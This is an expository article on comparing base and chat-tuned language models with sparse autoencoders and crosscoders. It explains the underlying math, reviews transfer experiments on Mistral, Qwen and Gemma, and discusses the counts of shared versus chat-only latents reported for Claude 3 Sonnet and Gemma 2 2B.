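# What Chat Tuning Adds to a Language Model's Features: Evidence from Sparse Autoencoders and Crosscoders

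## Base models, chat models and sparse dictionaries

Model diffing is the study of how two related language models differ internally. Often one is a base model, which continues text, and the other is a chat model, made by training the base model further to answer questions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Researchers break the internal activity of both models into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network built for this purpose, or a related network. They want to learn whether the further training adds new concepts or mostly teaches the model to use existing ones differently.

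A base model is the product of pretraining. Developers train a network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting model answers questions only by luck. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on post-training, explains that a base model given a quiz question may well continue with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists.

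Post-training turns this predictor into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, for which developers collect prompts $x_i$ with good responses $y_i$ and train the model to imitate the responses. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is still next-token prediction, on a different kind of text. Preference tuning generally comes next: people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Supervised fine-tuning updates all of the parameters, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, so nothing guarantees in advance that any part of the base model survives intact. On the other hand, fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining,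 and for that reason Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope.

Minder and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024 in both a base and a chat version. The chat version expects its input in a fixed format, the chat template. In an example from Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, the user types "knock knock", and the model receives a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the typed words, a marker that closes the turn, another line break, a second opening marker, the word "model" and a last line break. The model then writes "who is there", followed by the closing marker. The pieces added around the user's words are called template tokens, and many of the latents that look specific to the chat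 model are active mainly on them. According to Google's original report, *Gemma* (2024), the chat model can produce coherent text without the template, but such input is unlike what it was trained on and the output is probably worse.

### Activations and superposition

Gemma 2 2B processes text in 26 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. The stream's values at one token after a given layer are that layer's activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, this vector has 2,304 numbers (*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026).

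Comparing these vectors whole gives little information about how two models differ. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). It stayed at 0.96 or above at all three layers measured. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment concerns a later step than the one from base to chat. Even at 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by a vector 28 percent as long as either of them, and the cosine does not show what that difference contains.

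Going through the 2,304 numbers one at a time doesn't help much either. If we rotated all the axes of the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would compute exactly what it did before, so there is no particular reason to expect one number to stand for "French text" and another for "the speaker is angry". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a feature as a direction in the space, which need not line up with any axis. On this view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

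A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that handles dozens of languages, programming and the plots of novels presumably needs more. Superposition gets around this limit by using nearly perpendicular directions, whose possible number grows exponentially with the dimension. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. If each feature is rare, though, few others are active at the same time, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out much of the noise.

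Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. They say it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. For a model like Gemma, superposition is a well-motivated hypothesis, and the tools described next are built on that assumption.

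### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do so. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on recorded activations while the language model itself stays frozen. It takes in an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, and its encoder turns this into a much longer list of $M$ numbers:

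$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix and $b_{\text{enc}}$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After training, nearly all of the $M$ entries are zero for any given activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

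Each $d_i$ is a decoder vector, a fixed direction in the model's activation space. An entry of the dictionary, meaning the rule that sets $f_i$ together with the vector $d_i$, is a latent. Whatever the sum fails to capture, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. In its early form the SAE learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, which increases with the latents' total activation and is weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once and reconstruct the model's activation very well without explaining anything.

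For example, suppose an autoencoder with four latents receives the three-dimensional activation $x$ = (3.0, 1.3, 1.5), and its encoder computes 3, 2, −0.4 and −1.1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only latents 1 and 2 are active, with values 3 and 2. If their decoder vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the offset is zero, the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.2, 1.6). The error is (0, 0.1, −0.1), which has a squared length of 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the loss is 0.52.

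These two latents can reach a lower loss. Lowering the activations to 2.95 and 1.93 makes the fit slightly worse but reduces the penalty by more, bringing the total to about 0.513. This is shrinkage, the known side effect of an L1 penalty. For perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, each activation ends up $\lambda/2$ below its best-fitting value, and any activation whose best-fitting value is less than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. An SAE can also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving an activation and doubling the length of its decoder vector. Lieberum and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length 1. The crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once, instead multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector when computing the penalty. Newer SAEs mostly avoid shrinkage by limiting how many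 latents may be active instead of how strongly they activate. They either keep only the strongest few or learn an activation threshold for each latent.

Researchers judge a dictionary by measures such as L0, explained variance and the share of dead latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the toy case it was 2. Explained variance compares the dictionary's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation, so 100 percent is perfect reconstruction and 0 percent is no better than the guess. Dead latents never or almost never activate, so they are wasted capacity. Minder and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of Gemma 2 2B, and aimed for an L0 of 100, which means about one latent in 740 is active on a typical token. These dictionaries explain between 84 and 88 percent of the variance on held-out text. In one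 of them, 7.8 percent of the latents were dead after the first pass through the data.

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter to the model even when explained variance is high. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measuring how much worse its next-token predictions became. Predictions worsened more with SAEs on the residual stream than with SAEs on the output of a single component, even though both left about the same share of variance unexplained. They suspect that small errors in the residual stream do more harm because everything downstream depends on it. Studies of chat tuning that use the residual stream, such as that of Minder and colleagues, are susceptible to this problem.

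To measure changes in behaviour, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model's output at each position is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the divergence of one such distribution $P$ from another, $Q$, is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose a chat model, given a dubious request, assigns probability 0.9 to "I" (as in "I cannot help with that") and 0.1 to "Sure", and an experimenter alters its activations so that both become 0.5. The divergence of the altered output from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so the order has to stay fixed. Minder and colleagues put the altered distribution first.

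### Latents and features

A latent is part of the dictionary, whereas a feature is part of the language model. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, so Lieberum and colleagues called the learned directions "latents" to keep the two apart. Features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting any property that a human would understand, but that would exclude properties that a model has discovered and people have not. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

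The SAE's loss has terms for reconstruction error and sparsity, but none for whether the latents match the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the true structure as a separate claim that needs separate evidence. It describes two familiar ways that recovery can fail. A dictionary may split one concept across several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb a broader one. For example, if a latent for Paris takes over the "city" direction, the latent for cities does not activate on the word "Paris", so an inactive latent does not prove that the information is missing.

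Researchers can test how well an SAE recovers features by planting known features in synthetic data and counting how many it finds. In one such experiment, reported in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, an SAE that kept 20 latents per input recovered 98.4 percent of 128 planted features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4 percent. Nobody can do this count on Gemma, because its true features are unknown. Readable labels are also weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. The survey cites tests in which SAEs scored about as well on interpretability when the underlying network had random weights as when it was trained, at least in several of the settings tried.

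These problems are harder to handle when comparing two models. If a latent seems to be present in the chat model and absent from the base model, chat tuning may have created a new feature. Or the base model may have the same feature, but the dictionary spreads it over other latents or loses it in the reconstruction error.

Chat tuning could affect a feature such as refusal in three ways. Pretraining text is full of people declining to do things, so a base model could easily have a direction for refusal. Chat tuning might leave that feature unchanged. It might keep the direction but change when it activates, so that it also activates at the end of a harmful request, not only in the dialogue of a novel. Or it might create a direction that the base model lacks. The same possibilities apply to the chat model's other features. Earlier studies of fine-tuning tended to support the reuse of existing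 features, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. They also concede that their crosscoders have no mechanism for distinguishing a new latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

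## Using one model's dictionary on the other

A simple way to look for new features is to train an SAE on the base model and use it on the chat model. If chat tuning left the model's directions mostly unchanged, this SAE should reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as one trained on the chat model. To test this, researchers replace the chat model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

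In July 2024, researchers ran this test on Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, each paired with its chat version. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer of the residual stream, using text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the others had 32,768. The researchers then spliced each SAE into both models and tested it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text, without the chat template. They excluded the few activations with an unusually large norm (vector length), for reasons explained below.

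Their main measure was the share of the loss that the SAE recovers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the whole activation replaced by zeros. For Mistral's chat model, the clean loss was 1.70 and the zeroed loss was 10.37. Splicing in the base model's SAE gave a loss of 1.80, so it recovered 8.57/8.67, or just under 99 percent, of the loss added by zeroing.

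| Model tested | SAE trained on | Latents active per token | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B chat | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B base | base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B base | chat | 72 | 0.28 | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
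| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | base | 22 | 0.36 | 96.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | chat | 44 | 0.38 | 96.5% | 69.9% |

The recovered percentages make every dictionary look good. The zeroed Mistral model has a loss of 10.37, the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size of 32,000, so its predictions are no better than uniform guessing among all tokens. Almost any reconstruction would improve on that, and the researchers called the baseline very unrealistic. The raw increase in loss is more informative. By that measure too, the base SAE does nearly as well in Mistral's chat model as the chat model's own SAE, and in Qwen's chat model it does better.

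### Why loss and explained variance disagree

The base SAE looks worse when measured by explained variance. It leaves 39 percent of the variance in Mistral's chat activations unexplained, while the chat SAE leaves 31 percent. On Qwen the gap is twice as wide, even though the base SAE harms predictions less there than on Mistral.

The two measures can disagree because explained variance counts errors in every direction equally, while the loss counts only errors that later layers turn into worse predictions. If the base SAE misses something the chat model uses only when asked for help with a crime, the loss on ordinary web text and books will hardly change.

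The lost variance could come from changes other than new features. If chat tuning tilted an existing feature's direction until its cosine with the old one was 0.96, the old decoder vector could capture at most 0.96², or 92 percent, of the feature's squared length. The missing 8 percent is about the size of Mistral's gap, even though no feature has been added. A constant shift in the average activation would also count as error, because the base SAE's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ fits the base model's average.

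Applying the chat model's SAE to the base model helps a little. If chat tuning had only added features, the chat SAE would still contain the base model's directions and should work well on the base model. On Qwen it nearly does, explaining 69.9 percent of the variance, compared with 74.4 percent for the base model's own SAE. On Mistral, the chat SAE does worse on the base model than the base SAE does on the chat model. Added features alone cannot easily explain that result, unless the chat SAE, which has a limited number of latents, also dropped some directions needed to reconstruct the base model's activations.

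Lieberum and colleagues found a similar divergence in Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on the chat model by putting pretraining documents inside the chat template, and compared them with base SAEs on 1,024 responses that the chat model had written. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. The tilted directions described above would also fit their numbers, and they didn't run a test that could separate the two explanations.

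### Chat text and newer models

The tests in the table used no conversations, so the 2024 group also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and spliced the SAEs in at the tokens of its answers. The chat SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.46, and the base SAE raised it to 0.49. The two are again close, but both do badly, roughly tripling the loss. Neither was trained on conversations, so if the chat model has features that appear only in conversations, the chat SAE may well lack them too. In that case, its score is a poor standard for judging the base SAE.

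The loss on users' messages is hard to interpret because developers train chat models to write answers, not to predict what users type. Splicing in an SAE can even improve the model's predictions of users' messages, as Lieberum and colleagues saw with base SAEs in Gemma 2 9B.

Several groups have since repeated the test on newer models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, over 409,000 tokens of web text, base SAEs added 0.863 to the loss of the Gemma 2 2B base model and 0.886 to that of its chat version. The two increases are close, but both are large enough to show that the dictionary leaves out a great deal, so the comparison could easily miss a small difference between the models.

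*Llama Scope* (2024) took SAEs trained on every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and applied them to the chat version on 4,000 real chat histories. At layer 15, an SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. According to the paper, predictions on chat text may be more robust to small errors, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better. Performance got noticeably worse only at the last layer.

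*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same exception in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the base and chat versions with identical settings and compared them at six depths. In the chat model, the two sets behaved almost identically at layers 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the chat SAE did, especially while the model was answering instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that the base model's last layer lacks directions that matter for following instructions. But activations this close to the output largely determine which token comes next, which chat tuning trains directly, so a large change there need not involve new concepts.

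### Where transfer fails

The base SAEs poorly reconstructed activations with very large norms. These were less than 1 percent of activations and occurred mostly at the beginning-of-text marker and certain line breaks. When the 2024 group put them back into the Mistral test, the variance explained by the base SAE fell from 60.9 to 32.2 percent. On Qwen it fell from 59.2 to −160 percent, far worse than always guessing the average activation.

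Leaving such tokens out has become common practice. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), *Llama Scope* and both generations of Google's Gemma Scope suites exclude start, end and padding tokens. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filters out activations with extremely large norms, which are often at the first token. For the chat SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also skipped the template tokens before the user's message, partly because those tokens' activations have large norms. This is a sensible way to stabilise training, but it's awkward for model diffing, where template tokens matter a great deal.

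SAEs transferred poorly between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B, even without the outliers. In the chat version, the base SAE raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and its squared error was about 16 times that of guessing the average. The chat SAE did even worse in the base model, where 6,928 of its latents were active on a typical token. The researchers attributed the failure to the weights, which differ between the two versions far more than is usual after fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but three pairs of models are too few to confirm it. Even if it is correct, the chat model may not have new features, because a rotation of the kind described earlier would preserve every feature and still make the old dictionary useless.

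A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for coding and mathematics. A base SAE worked nearly as well in a mathematics version of Mistral-7B, raising the loss by 0.16 instead of 0.15, although explained variance dropped from 68 to 58 percent. In a Python version of the first Gemma 2B, the base SAE raised the loss by 4.21 instead of 0.51. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so comparing activations may be a quick way to predict whether an SAE will transfer. However, the Python model was built on Gemma's chat version and probably inherited its problem. The students also tested on general text, so they learned little about features for code or mathematics.

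### Adapting a base SAE to the chat model

When a base SAE fits the chat model imperfectly, a little further training can fix most of the problem. The 2024 group trained the Mistral base SAE, originally trained on 800 million tokens, on chat-model activations from another 5 million. With the outliers included, the adapted SAE explained 65.4 percent of the variance, close to the 69.4 percent of the chat SAE trained from scratch, and it used fewer latents per token (86 against 101). On Qwen, further training on 2.5 million tokens raised the explained variance from −160 to 74.2 percent, against 76.2 for the chat SAE. The researchers did not check whether the adapted latents were still as easy to interpret.

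McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made this the standard method for a whole model family. They trained SAEs on the base versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned a copy of each SAE on conversations. The users' messages came from two public datasets, and the matching Gemma chat model generated the replies. This addresses the lack of chat data in the earlier tests. It also makes each chat dictionary directly comparable with its base dictionary, because each chat latent began as a known base latent. The distance each latent moves during fine-tuning can also be used to compare models. However, the two dictionaries may agree partly because one began as a copy of the other.

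Comparable pairs are harder to find for Qwen's models. *Qwen-Scope* covers six base models and one chat model, but not that chat model's base version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs from scratch on three Qwen3 chat models, and *Qwen-Scope* covers the base versions of two of these. The two suites can be compared, but they differ in training text, number of latents and the rule that keeps latents inactive, and any of these differences could make a latent appear in only one dictionary.

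Other researchers keep the base model's dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning on narrow bad data can make a model misbehave broadly, uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o with pretraining documents, to analyze post-trained versions of the model as they process conversations. A fixed dictionary makes it easy to see which existing latents become more active after training, but it has no latent for any new direction that post-training creates.

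### How a new feature could go unnoticed

The successful transfers are good evidence that base and chat models share most of their directions, at least in the early and middle layers and for predicting ordinary text. They are much weaker evidence about whether chat tuning also adds a few features.

Suppose chat tuning creates a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, and the base SAE misses it completely. Suppose each miss raises the loss on that token by 5 units, making the right token about 150 times less probable than it should be. This would be a serious failure wherever the feature matters, such as at the first word of a refusal. Yet it would add only 0.005 to the average loss, a quarter of the small gap between the two SAEs in Mistral's chat model. If the feature accounted for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, missing it would lower explained variance by only about 0.01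 percentage points.

The base SAE's average score can't show whether such a feature exists. To find out, researchers have to compare the two models one latent at a time, which they can do by training a joint dictionary on both.

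## Crosscoders and the first counts of shared and chat-only latents

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a joint dictionary, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). They asked readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting. Much of it is about following a feature through several layers of a single model, but the crosscoder can also be used to compare two models.

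### One set of activations, two decoders

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes in the base model's activation $h^{\text{base}}$ and the chat model's activation $h^{\text{chat}}$ from the same layer. A single encoder combines them into one list of latent activations:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\, h^{\text{base}}(x) + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\, h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

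This is what an ordinary SAE would compute if the two activations were one long vector. For Gemma 2 2B, that vector would have 4,608 numbers. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

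Each latent therefore has one activation but two decoder vectors, which may point in different directions. This solves a problem with the transfer tests, where a rotated feature looked like a failure of the base SAE. A crosscoder can learn the feature's old direction for the base model and its new direction for the chat model in a single latent.

Because the two models share each latent's activation, a latent that is active on a token is active for both. If chat tuning changes only the tokens on which a feature such as refusal activates, no single latent can describe the difference exactly, and the crosscoder may divide the feature between two latents.

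Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have concatenated the vectors and used the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. With concatenation, the penalty per unit of activation is √2, or about 1.41, for one shared latent and 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate latents, one for each model, so sharing lowers the penalty by almost 30 percent. With the sum, the penalty is 2 in both cases, so it does not favor the shared latent.

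Lindsey and colleagues recommend the joined version only when finding model-specific features is unimportant. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the joined version produces no model-specific latents. Whether a crosscoder finds any "new" latents therefore depends partly on the form of the penalty.

### The relative decoder norm

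To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of their two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this score, the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(i) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\ \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right)$$

The score is 0 when the chat vector has length zero, 0.5 when the vectors are equally long, and 1 when the base vector has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Latents with other scores get no label.

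In a small example, a crosscoder has two latents active on a token, with values 3 and 2. Latent 1 has the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) for the base model and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the chat model. Latent 2 has (0, 0, 0.2) for the base model and (0, 0, 1) for the chat model. If the offsets are zero, the base reconstruction is (3, 0, 0.4) and the chat reconstruction is (2.4, 1.8, 2). Both of latent 1's vectors have length 1, so its score is 0.5 and it counts as shared, even though the vectors point in somewhat different directions.

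Latent 2 has a score of ½ × (1 + (1 − 0.2)/1) = 0.9, just inside the chat-only band. But its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector, and it adds 0.4 to the base reconstruction. The label "chat-only" therefore covers a range of scores, and the crosscoder can still use a latent with that label to reconstruct the base model's activations. The shared band is also fairly wide. At a score of 0.6, the base vector is 20 percent shorter than the chat vector.

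The cutoffs are a convention. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets them separately for each crosscoder by fitting a mixture of bell curves to its scores, so two latents with the same score can get different labels in different crosscoders.

### Three groups in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups based on the lengths of their decoder vectors in the two models. Most had vectors of similar length in both. Between 4,000 and 5,000 had a substantial vector only in the base model, and about as many had one only in the fine-tuned model. Each of these model-specific groups made up less than half a percent of the dictionary.

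Lindsey and colleagues read the middle group as features that both models have, and the outer groups as features that fine-tuning had removed or added. For almost all latents in the middle group, the vectors in the two models were closely aligned, which supports the view that these latents stand for the same concepts in both. For a few thousand, though, the similarity was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate further. There are about as many of these exceptions as there are latents in either outer group, so a count of model-specific latents could miss a good part of what fine-tuning changed.

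Some of the base-only latents responded to conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one that was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Chat tuning might plausibly replace such a latent, since the base model's training text would have covered many kinds of assistant and the chat model has to be one in particular. But Lindsey and colleagues had picked their examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the latents in the outer groups. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active there.

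They expected the crosscoder to be a better choice than a base SAE when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. Ordinary chat tuning uses only a small share, so by that reasoning it is a less obvious case for a crosscoder.

### Why the outer groups were hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined the unreadable latents in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, and counted a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative decoder norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

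They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the error in both models. If a latent reduces error by more than its penalty, sharing it about doubles the net benefit. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to be useful on many tokens to be included, and it may achieve this by combining several concepts.

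To test the idea, they made synthetic activations from known features. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones, as in the real models. The second case is probably closer to real language models, whose features seem to outnumber the latents even in Anthropic's largest dictionaries.

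Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared features and gave them a much lower penalty, which left less shared information for the other latents to encode. Most of the exclusive latents now responded to a single concept, and these concepts related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. The training method was therefore at least partly why the earlier exclusive latents had mixed concepts, and that mixing did not mean the models had no interpretable differences.

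The two models also always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which was puzzling because the chat model should have more if chat tuning mostly adds features. On synthetic data, the crosscoder's exclusive latents followed the true proportions, with no built-in balance. Removing chat transcripts from the real crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the two sides stayed equal.

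The balance did appear when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both synthetic models the same features but made some of them activate at different times in the two models. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. This setup is a controlled version of the earlier refusal example. The result suggests that some exclusive latents in Claude may come from features that both models have but that activate in new contexts after fine-tuning.

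### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers could not check the Claude results, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and published their crosscoder (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). It has 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension of the residual stream. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

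Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead of Gemma's chat template, which often breaks the base model. This let both models read the same text and made the comparison cleaner, but it left out the template tokens. They suspected that some chat-specific features are most active on those tokens, in which case their crosscoder could have missed them.

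An average of 81 latents were active on each token, and the crosscoder explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations. Splicing in its reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. Increases of that size lower the typical probability of the correct token by more than a third, so the crosscoder leaves out much that both models use. Kissane and colleagues considered it good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

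The three groups appeared again. As in Claude, the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned vectors, with a few notable exceptions. The replicators counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, whereas the two numbers were nearly equal in Claude. They didn't know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup.

Minder and colleagues later counted the latents in the same crosscoder using their own bands:

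| Label | Relative decoder norm | Latents | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 98 | 0.6% |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 14,652 | 89.4% |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 265 | 1.6% |
| No label | all other scores | 1,369 | 8.4% |

The two counts differ even though they come from the same crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues gave no cutoffs for their count, and they used a different score. Their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, divides the length of the chat vector by the sum of both lengths. On that scale, a score of 0.9 means that the base vector is a ninth as long as the chat vector, and a latent at Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 scores only 0.83. Kissane and colleagues' band for shared latents, 0.3 to 0.7, is also much wider than it looks next to Minder and colleagues' band, because at its upper edge the base vector is less than half as long as the chat vector.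 Counts from different papers can be compared only after converting the scores to the same scale.

The scores also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are longer overall, its decoder vectors tend to be longer too, which shifts every score. The replication code avoids this by rescaling both models' activations to the same average length. In Minder and colleagues' own crosscoders, larger activations in the chat model moved the whole distribution of scores towards the chat-only end.

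Kissane and colleagues looked at only a few latents and chose the most interesting. Latent 15, a shared latent, seems to activate at the end of an acronym in parentheses, where it makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. Latent 2325, specific to the chat model, seems to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. Latent 12698, specific to the base model, seems to activate as the assistant begins its reply.

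They suggested that fine-tuning may have to replace outdated representations of conversations. The last two latents fit that explanation, but they could also be parts of a single representation of the handover from user to assistant that the crosscoder split between the models. A commenter on the post offered another explanation for base-only latents. If fine-tuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could absorb it into the chat decoder's constant offset. The feature would then appear to exist only in the base model, even though the chat model used it on every token.

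### From a short vector to a missing concept

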